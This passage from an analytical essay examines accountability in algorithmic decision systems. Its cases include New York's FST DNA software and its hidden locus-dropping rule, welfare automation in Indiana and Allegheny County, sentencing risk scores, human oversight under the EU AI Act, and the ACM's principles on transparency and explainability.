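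FST calculated an LR at each of 15 loci and multiplied the 15 values together. It did this four times, once each with genetic data for Asian, Black, Caucasian and Hispanic populations, and OCME reported the lowest result. Analysts also gave the result a verbal label. An LR from 1 to 10 was "limited" support for the claim that the suspect had contributed DNA, 10 to 100 was "moderate", 100 to 1,000 was "strong", and anything higher was "very strong".

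The rule Mitchell added concerns alleles, the variants of DNA found at a locus. Each person has two per locus, one from each parent. Buckleton and Curran (2020) explain in *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software* that FST added up the frequencies of the alleles detected at a locus in the evidence. If the total was 97 percent or more in any of the four populations, FST ignored the locus in all four calculations, which is equivalent to giving it an LR of 1.

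Suppose the alleles at one locus total 98 percent in one population and 90 percent in the other three. FST drops the locus. In this invented example, the change affects two suspects in opposite ways:

| Suspect | LR from the other 14 loci | LR at the dropped locus | LR from all 15 loci | LR after the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, who has an allele missing from the mixture | 150 | 0.2 | 30 (moderate) | 150 (strong) |
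| B, whose alleles are both in the mixture | 80 | 1.5 | 120 (strong) | 80 (moderate) |

The locus is evidence that A did not contribute, but it is not conclusive because A's missing allele might have dropped out. FST ignores the locus, which makes the evidence against A look five times as strong and slightly benefits B.

Most people are in B's position. If the detected alleles make up 97 percent of those in a population, the chance that both of a random person's alleles are among them is about 0.97 × 0.97, or 94 percent. The locus can be valuable evidence for the remaining 6 percent, even though ignoring it seems harmless because it reveals little about most people.

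### Testing the rule

After the unsealing, Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues ran FST with the rule on and off for *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019). They used 439 mixtures with known contributors from OCME's own validation study. The rule affected 104 of the mixtures, or 23.7 percent. The researchers then chose 40 affected mixtures and compared each with 700 people who had not contributed to it, making 28,000 comparisons.

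The team concluded that the rule skewed results toward "false inclusion", meaning an LR above 1 for someone whose DNA was not in the sample. It also found that the rule skewed results the other way for true contributors, making FST less accurate for both groups. The team found no evidence that OCME had meant to disadvantage defendants.

The tables in the paper's appendix give less support to the claim about false inclusion. These are the wrongly included non-contributors, by the label OCME would have used:

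| Support for inclusion | Rule off | Rule on |
|---|---:|---:|
| Limited | 18 | 14 |
| Moderate | 4 | 7 |
| Strong | 0 | 1 |
| Very strong | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 23 |

The totals are equal because the rule added five false inclusions and removed five others (the paper's text gives four). Among all non-contributors, 73 labels moved toward exclusion and 43 toward inclusion. The rule raised the number of false inclusions labeled "moderate" or higher from 5 to 9, but these numbers are too small to establish a general tendency.

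The conflict arises partly because Matthews and colleagues describe the skew from graphs that plot all four LRs for each comparison, whereas the tables use only the lowest, the one OCME reported. The graphs also include changes that would make no practical difference, such as a rise from one in a billion to one in a hundred million. The tables therefore better reflect what a jury would have heard, and they show no overall skew against innocent people.

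The team also compares its false-inclusion rate of 0.08 percent with the 0.03 percent in OCME's validation study. The rule cannot explain the difference, because the rate was also 0.08 percent with the rule off. The 40 mixtures were probably harder than average.

A rule that is neutral on average can still remove the evidence that would have cleared a particular defendant, and five comparisons became false inclusions. Before 2016, that defendant's lawyer could not have known to ask about the rule.

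### OCME's defense and the courts

In June 2017 Eugene Lien, an assistant director at OCME, said in an affidavit that the lab did not have to submit the change to the state commission because it "did not affect the methodology of the program". The lab had run a "performance check" instead of a new validation, retesting some of the old samples and 1,246 non-contributor profiles. The commission's DNA subcommittee later reviewed a complaint from defense lawyers and found no merit in it.

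Lien's position is hard to reconcile with later testimony from his own office. At the hearing in *Burrus*, OCME's Craig O'Connor agreed that the fixes to the code were a "material modification", the term that an FBI-based working group's guidelines use for a change that may have a consequential effect on results. But he thought a performance check was enough.

O'Connor also replied to the 2019 paper, saying that it matched OCME's own check, in which the rule could raise or lower an LR slightly and nearly all non-contributors' LRs stayed well below 1. John Buckleton, a forensic scientist who testified for the prosecution, said that the rule affected both sides about equally. Under cross-examination, Matthews agreed with that conclusion for the overall statistics on OCME's validation data. This significant concession fits the tables better than the paper's summary does.

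Buckleton doubted that the rule had been necessary, because he thought OCME's other changes had fixed the negative ratio. He denied that anyone had hidden the rule, since a comment in the code plainly described it. Mitchell had told him that a mention of the rule was dropped from OCME's published article during editing. That may well be true, but people outside the lab would not learn of the rule from a comment in secret code.

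He also said that programmers find errors by testing software, and that he had never seen a code review find one. The FST rule doesn't fit this view well. Buckleton called it a deliberate choice, not an error, but outsiders learned of it because Adams read the code. They needed to run the program to learn how much the rule mattered.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. A Legal Aid lawyer and Clinton Hughes, defense counsel in *Burrus*, were among the 2019 paper's authors, and the defense paid Matthews $1,800 for her work on the case. Buckleton helped develop STRmix, OCME's replacement for FST. Adversarial testing can work despite such interests as long as each side can check the other's work, and Matthews's team posted its data and scripts online.

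New York judges have disagreed about whether juries should hear FST results. The state's *Frye* test requires that the relevant scientists generally accept a method. Judge Mark Dwyer excluded FST in 2015 and again in 2017. In his later written opinion, *The People of the State of New York v. Marcus Thompson* (2019), he called FST a "black box" and argued that scientists could not accept a program OCME would not let them study. He admitted that most trial judges had disagreed with him.

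In *People v. Williams* (2020), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Special Topics in Forensics*, New York's highest court ruled that a trial judge should have held a *Frye* hearing before admitting FST results, but that the error was harmless. The ruling did not itself make the results inadmissible, as the law blog post *The New York Court of Appeals Returns* (2022) points out. A New Jersey appeals court went further and found that FST was not generally accepted.

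Chun held the hearing in *Burrus* and admitted the evidence in September 2023. He declined to follow New Jersey and found that the prosecution's experts had answered the criticisms persuasively. He wrote that objections to the 97 percent rule concerned the weight of the evidence, which a jury could judge after cross-examination. That answer is reasonable for a 2023 trial, but it would not have helped the people OCME tested before Adams read the code, because their lawyers did not know the rule existed.

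The ruling also does not give future defendants a right to see the code. In *The People v. John Wakefield* (DiFiore 2022), the state's highest court upheld the use of TrueAllele, a commercial rival, after a *Frye* hearing, even though the defense never received its source code.

### Programs that disagree

Outsiders who cannot read a program's code can still compare its results with those of another program built for the same job. Matthews, Northup and colleagues ran FST and two open-source programs, LRmix and EuroForMix, on OCME's validation mixtures in *When Trusted Black Boxes Don’t Agree* (2020). The programs' average results differed. For people whose DNA was not in a mixture, LRmix leaned more toward exclusion than FST, while EuroForMix leaned more toward inclusion.

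The team measured the disagreement with an F statistic, which compares the spread between the programs' averages with the spread of results within each program. The statistic was over 8,000 with default settings and fell below 100 when the team matched the settings to FST's as closely as possible. Most of the measured disagreement therefore came from settings such as the assumed drop-out rate rather than from the programs' underlying models.

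Matthews and colleagues stress that even the remaining differences were statistically significant. But significance means little with samples this large. Each average covered about 1,200 results for contributors or 336,000 for non-contributors. For groups of equal size, the standard deviation of the averages divided by the standard deviation within groups is √(F/n), where n is the number of results per group. An F of 100 would mean a ratio of under 2 percent with 336,000 results per group, but about 29 percent with 1,200, which is considerable. The paper does not specify which data its F statistics describe.

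Outside review matters partly because the software's settings can change its results. When the team varied the drop-out rate in LRmix, the average LR for true contributors moved from one side of 1 to the other. A jury that hears a single number cannot tell how much it depends on the settings chosen.

Disagreements in individual cases can be much larger than these averages. In *People v. Robinson*, a post-conviction case, two commercial programs analyzed a mixture from a fingernail. Both favored excluding the defendant, but TrueAllele gave a figure in the trillions and STRmix gave 666, which the laboratory classed as uninformative. A more complete DNA profile of the victim later raised the STRmix figure to 1,980. The case shows that a defendant could have strong evidence for exclusion or none, depending on which program the laboratory owned. It does not show that one program would support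 conviction and the other acquittal, since both favored exclusion.

### Proposed Rule 707

The federal courts have considered a new rule for machine-generated evidence. Under proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, a party that offered such evidence without an expert witness would have to meet the reliability standards that Rule 702 sets for expert testimony. The evidence would have to be based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The advisory committee published the proposal for comment in August 2025 and deferred action on it in May 2026.

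The rule would probably not have applied to FST. Analysts testified about OCME's results as experts, so Rule 702 already applied in federal cases. Most FST cases were in state courts, where the federal rules do not apply. Extending the proposal to all machine-generated evidence would have added little in Johnson's case, because Caproni concluded under the existing standard that the defense needed the code.

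Requiring an expert also helps only if the expert knows what the program does. An OCME analyst could run FST hundreds of times without learning that it had dropped a locus, because the program did not warn users.

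## People, institutions and remedies

Reading a program's code can reveal how it handles data, but not what happens to people after an agency adopts it. Matthews's eighth antipattern is "Failing to Measure the Social Impact of Deployed Systems". Organizations mostly buy software to save money or time, so they measure those savings and overlook harm to other people unless someone decides to measure that too.

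### Indiana and Allegheny County

Both of Matthews's examples come from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*. In the first, Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to process applications for food stamps, cash assistance and Medicaid. Call centers and online forms replaced caseworkers who had each looked after particular families. Matthews writes that errors made it almost impossible for many people to submit their paperwork, and that the state treated any departure from the process as a refusal to cooperate and canceled their benefits.

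Eubanks reports about a million denials in the project's first three years, 54 percent more than in the three years before. Automation can't explain the whole increase of roughly 350,000, because the new system reached only about two-thirds of Indiana's counties and a recession was pushing up the number of applicants. The economists Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer later got a better estimate by comparing counties that had the system with counties that did not. One year after automation, enrollment had fallen by 15 percent for food stamps, 24 percent for cash assistance and 4 percent for Medicaid. The state could have made this comparison itself during the rollout.

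Indiana ended the contract in 2009. It sued IBM, and the courts eventually ordered the company to pay the state about $78 million. People who had lost benefits were not parties to the contract and had to rely on constitutional law. In *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the Indiana Supreme Court agreed with them that the denial notices explained too little to satisfy due process.

Matthews's other example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county introduced in 2016 to help hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. It scores each referral from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the county will later remove the child from home. Removal is a proxy for abuse, which the county can't observe directly. Eubanks also objects that the score draws on records of public services, which contain more data on poor families than on families who pay for private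 therapy or drug treatment.

Later evaluations seem to conflict. Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince evaluated the tool for the county in 2019 and found that it modestly improved the identification of children who needed further help. It also narrowed the gap between Black and white children in how often the county opened a case. But in 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues calculated that if decisions had been based on the score alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The staff's actual decisions reduced the gap to 9 points.

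Both findings can be true, because Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared staff who had the tool with staff who didn't, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared staff who had the tool with the tool on its own. Neither study shows whether the county investigated the right families, because the county's own workers decided which families "needed further help".

Allegheny is also an odd example of failing to measure, because the county commissioned and published outside evaluations, which Indiana did not do before expanding its system. The case against the Allegheny tool is better described as a dispute about what the county should measure.

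### Scoring one goal of sentencing

An agency can also change its goals by automating one of them. Matthews takes this argument from Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms. A criminal sentence is meant to keep an offender from committing more crimes, deter other people, rehabilitate the offender and punish justly. A risk score is relevant only to the first of these purposes. Green argues that a judge who sees a score for that purpose but not for the others will give that purpose too much weight, even though no legislature has voted to change the purposes of sentencing.

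Suppose a 19-year-old and a 45-year-old commit the same burglary. The younger man will probably get the higher risk score, since offending declines with age. But many judges consider a teenager less to blame. The score therefore favors a longer sentence for him, even though being less to blame is a reason for a shorter one.

Green and Yiling Chen tested the idea in 2021 with 2,140 laypeople who made simulated decisions. In a task about releasing defendants before trial, participants who saw a risk assessment reacted more strongly to increases in risk. In a task about government loans, they became more cautious and gave out 8.3 percent less aid. The assessments also changed how much people cared about risk, so better predictions did not simply lead to better decisions.

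Real judges seem harder to sway. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia and found that risk scores affected sentences, but judges kept showing leniency to young defendants with high scores and appeared to use the scores less over time. Green is right that a score can crowd out other goals. A profession with settled habits can resist this, but a new hotline worker or loan officer may not have such habits.

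### Blaming the computer, and blaming the pilot

Matthews's ninth antipattern, "Inappropriately Defining the Role and Responsibility of Humans in the Decision-Making Process", covers two opposite faults. In one, an official avoids a painful choice by saying "I just do what the computer tells me". Even a judge with full legal power to overrule a risk score has a reason to follow it. If he releases a high-scoring defendant who commits another crime, people will ask why he ignored the warning, whereas nobody will know if he detains someone who would have done no harm.

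The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the other fault a "moral crumple zone". A human operator with limited control takes the blame, which protects the automated system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

Elish's example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings, and they put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover. They received much of the blame. Elish argues that automation can make pilots' skills decline, so that they are least prepared when they have to take over.

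In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal placed the blame elsewhere, convicting Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the AF447 crash and fining each the maximum of €225,000. According to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible" because they could have acted sooner on the known icing problem and on inadequate pilot training. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that a lower court had acquitted them in 2023, finding some imprudence but no indisputable causal link to the crash. Airbus announced in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, so the conviction is not final.

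The judgment supports Elish's reading, but it took 17 years. Few disputes over software involve flight recorders, an official accident inquiry and a criminal trial, so a hotline worker or a nurse in the same position is much less likely to get a correction.

### Who would report the error?

Matthews suggests that people may do more good by investigating reports of errors than by "rubber-stamping each decision". An organization could spend part of what it saves through automation on teams with the power to change outcomes, and reward them for finding bugs. The system would supply the detailed information the teams need.

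The proposal has a clear advantage over routine approval. Someone who approves hundreds of mostly correct decisions a day tends to stop checking them, whereas a complaint directs attention to one case and usually brings new information. For example, an Indiana applicant whose documents went missing knew that she had sent them.

But many people don't complain even when they know about a decision. KFF, a health-policy research organization, found that when private Medicare plans denied advance approval for treatment in 2023, patients and doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the time. The plans fully or partly reversed 81.7 percent of the appealed denials. People probably appeal the stronger cases, so the reversal rate for the rest would have been lower, but hardly zero. Not all of these decisions involved an algorithm, but they show how small a share of errors a complaints team might see.

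Other errors produce no complaints. Job applicants rarely learn why they were rejected, and the defendants in New York did not know that FST had dropped a locus. People are also unlikely to complain about mistakes in their favor. If the Allegheny tool gives a low score to a child in danger, the family has no reason to object, and the child may be too young to do so.

The complaints team is a good way to correct individual cases, but it gives a poor estimate of how many need correcting. An organization that adopted Matthews's proposal would therefore also need to examine a random sample of decisions, including favorable ones, and test the system with paired cases that differ in one detail. The third-party testing that Matthews recommends elsewhere in the essay would cover part of this.

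Green goes further in a 2022 article, "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms". He reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies assign them. Worse, the promise of human oversight can make a faulty system seem acceptable. He proposes that agencies justify their use of an algorithm before adopting it, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

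Allegheny provides some evidence against the most pessimistic version of this view. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a period when a technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They could compare the score with the caller's account and other records, which a person who sees only the score cannot do.

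The EU's AI Act relies heavily on oversight of the kind Green criticizes. *Article 14*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. At least two competent people must also separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

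The 2026 amendments kept the article's wording but delayed its application to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission may limit the requirement for some products if other EU law protects people at least as well.

Article 14 avoids one of the faults Matthews describes, because it gives overseers real authority by letting them stop the system. It does not answer Green's criticism, because it does not expressly require anyone to test whether overseers catch errors. Making overseers aware of over-reliance also does not necessarily prevent it.

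### Transparency without accountability

A system is transparent if outsiders can see how it works or how well it performs. Someone is accountable for it if they must answer for the results and another party can make them repair any harm. Matthews's tenth antipattern, "Providing Transparency without Specifying Accountability", is to supply the information without saying who must answer for the results. An essay from the Social Science Research Council raises the same objection to remedies such as transparency and a "human in the loop", which often don't specify who must deal with the harm.

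New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The summary includes "impact ratios", each group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 20 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.5. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city set no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5, keep using the tool and still comply with the local law. Rejected applicants can sue under general discrimination law, but they must bring the case themselves.

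Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found published audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, and the law gives employers broad discretion to decide that it doesn't apply to them. The New York State Comptroller's 2025 audit of the city's enforcement found that the responsible department had received two complaints in two years. This also relates to the ninth antipattern, because applicants can't report a missing audit of a tool they don't know about. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) describes a related gap between standards and practice in auditing DNA software.

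Matthews refers readers to *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), in which Joshua Kroll and colleagues describe how to hold an agency to its rules without publishing them. The agency first issues a cryptographic commitment, a sealed digital envelope containing the rule. Later it proves mathematically that a given decision followed that rule. The agency can't change the rule without issuing a new commitment, so had OCME used this method, outsiders would at least have known that it had altered FST. The proof doesn't show that the rule is good, and somebody still needs the power to object.

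### The six actions

Matthews calls her closing recommendations a "wish list" for scientists and researchers. She doesn't match them to the antipatterns, so the matches below are an interpretation.

| Action | Antipatterns it addresses | What it leaves to lawmakers or buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Point out a system's assumptions and limitations to users and other developers | 4, and partly 2 and 6 | Buyers must heed the warnings |
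| 2. Use professional codes and principles to lobby inside one's own organization for systems that can explain their outputs | 2, and partly 10 | Managers must pay for it, and buyers must ask for it |
| 3. Give priority to research on explanation and transparency | 2, and partly 10 | Someone must require the new methods in practice |
| 4. Distinguish learning from the past from reproducing it | 1 | Lawmakers decide how far to correct for past injustice |
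| 5. Set up teams to investigate errors, reward them, and enable third-party testing | 7 and 9 | Buyers must refuse restrictive contracts, and lawmakers must protect testers |
| 6. Give people recourse, including a way to inspect their data and add evidence | 5 and 6, and partly 10 | Lawmakers must create a right to notice, a hearing and a remedy |

None of the six actions deals directly with malicious training, the third antipattern, although third-party testers might discover its effects. The omission of the eighth antipattern is more surprising. Matthews asks researchers to consider their obligations to the people a system judges and to ask how its owners will find flaws after launch, but she doesn't include measuring social impact among the six actions.

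Researchers have the least control over the fifth and sixth actions, which would help affected people most. A developer can build a scriptable interface that lets outsiders submit thousands of test cases automatically, but the vendor decides who may use it. An agency buying software has more leverage because it can refuse to sign unless the contract permits independent tests and publication of the results.

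### The ACM's statements of 2022 and 2023

Matthews pursued several of these ideas through the ACM. She was lead author of *Comments in Response to RFI* (2022), which the ACM's US policy committee filed with the White House science office in March of that year. In it, she recommended sorting systems into tiers by their effect on people, regardless of the algorithm's complexity. Systems affecting life and liberty would need independent verification, audit trails and a review of past failures. This approach would have covered Idaho's simple budget formula as well as a neural network.

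The tiers reappear in the ACM's *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems*, published in October 2022 with Baeza-Yates and Matthews as lead authors. The statement replaced the seven principles of 2017 with nine. Matthews told Clarkson University (2022) that developers should produce enough evidence of a system's legitimacy and reliability "so that users do not need to place blind trust in them". Four of the changes closely match her essay, but it can't be the source of every change, because eight other people made important contributions to the statement.

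Third-party testing was absent from the 2017 list, but developers now "should facilitate" it. A footnote suggests giving testers access and removing contract terms that discourage publication, which correspond to the essay's points about scriptable interfaces and DeWitt clauses. Institutions also become responsible for the whole system as deployed in their setting, as well as for its separate parts. This addresses the reuse of a component in a new context, where each supplier might otherwise blame another.

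The change on trade secrets is smaller than it first appears, because Baeza-Yates and Matthews keep the 2017 exception that limits access to qualified people. They add that secrecy must not limit third-party scrutiny or excuse developers from acknowledging and repairing errors. So a defense expert could see the code under a protective order even though the public might not.

The provisions on redress improved only in part. The principle is as weak as it was in 2017, but a later passage requires organizations to pair transparency with a way for affected people to seek meaningful redress, and rejects the use of transparency to shift responsibility to others. Organizations should also document how they will fix a detected problem and when they would suspend the system. The statement also fills the gap in the six actions by saying that organizations should routinely assess the impact of the systems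 they use. Like its predecessor, it has no legal force.

Matthews also helped write the ACM's 2023 principles for generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images. In an interview for BigDATAwire's *Regs Needed for High-Risk AI, ACM Says* (2023), she distinguished riskier uses of such systems from using them to write a poem or on a subject the user knows well enough to check. The principles include "correctability", under which providers should maintain public repositories where people can record a system's errors. This usefully extends her idea of error reports, since one user can learn from a mistake another noticed.

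Matthews's documented policy work since then has all been on committees. Her Clarkson home page lists a National Science Foundation advisory committee on computing, from 2023 to 2025, and the AI policy committee of IEEE-USA, an engineers' association.

### Explainability and accuracy

Matthews's position on whether explainability reduces accuracy seems to have moved. In the essay she writes that there are "often tradeoffs between explainability and accuracy", and argues that an explanation may be worth some lost accuracy in high-stakes decisions. In the 2022 statement, she and Baeza-Yates write that in many cases "there is no trade-off". The two sentences don't strictly contradict each other, because a trade-off could be common in some kinds of work and absent in others. But the second changes the burden of proof, because a vendor can no longer assume that secrecy or complexity leads to better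 decisions.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the strongest case for this in 2019, in "Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead". She argues that an explanation added afterwards can't be completely faithful to a black box, because if it were, it would do the same job and nobody would need the black box. She also argues that when data are noisy, many different models fit them about equally well, and a large set of good models will probably include a simple one.

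Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. On data from Broward County, Florida, a short list of rules was about as accurate. It predicts a new arrest within two years for:

1. men aged 18 to 20;
2. people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses;
3. anyone with more than three prior offenses.

For everyone else, the rules predict no arrest. A defendant can check them by hand and correct a wrong count of prior offenses. A male defendant can also see that his sex counts against him, which a secret score can hide, and ask whether that is fair. But matching the score's accuracy is a modest achievement, because both methods are wrong about a third of the time.

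Recent evidence mostly supports Rudin for data that fit in a table, such as income, age and payment history. In a 2025 study, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven interpretable models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets. The interpretable models add up a separate curve for each feature, so a loan officer can see how many points an applicant's debt took off the score. Across 68,500 runs, the researchers found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

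Newer black-box models may again be more accurate than interpretable ones. Also in 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables, beat carefully tuned rivals on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. A bank or court would have to decide whether any improvement on its own data justified giving up a model that people can check.

Text and images are different, because no model simple enough to read line by line comes close to a modern language model at summarizing a medical history or judging a résumé. The 2022 wording therefore fits decisions about bail, credit and benefits better than it fits much of the software that employers and hospitals now buy.
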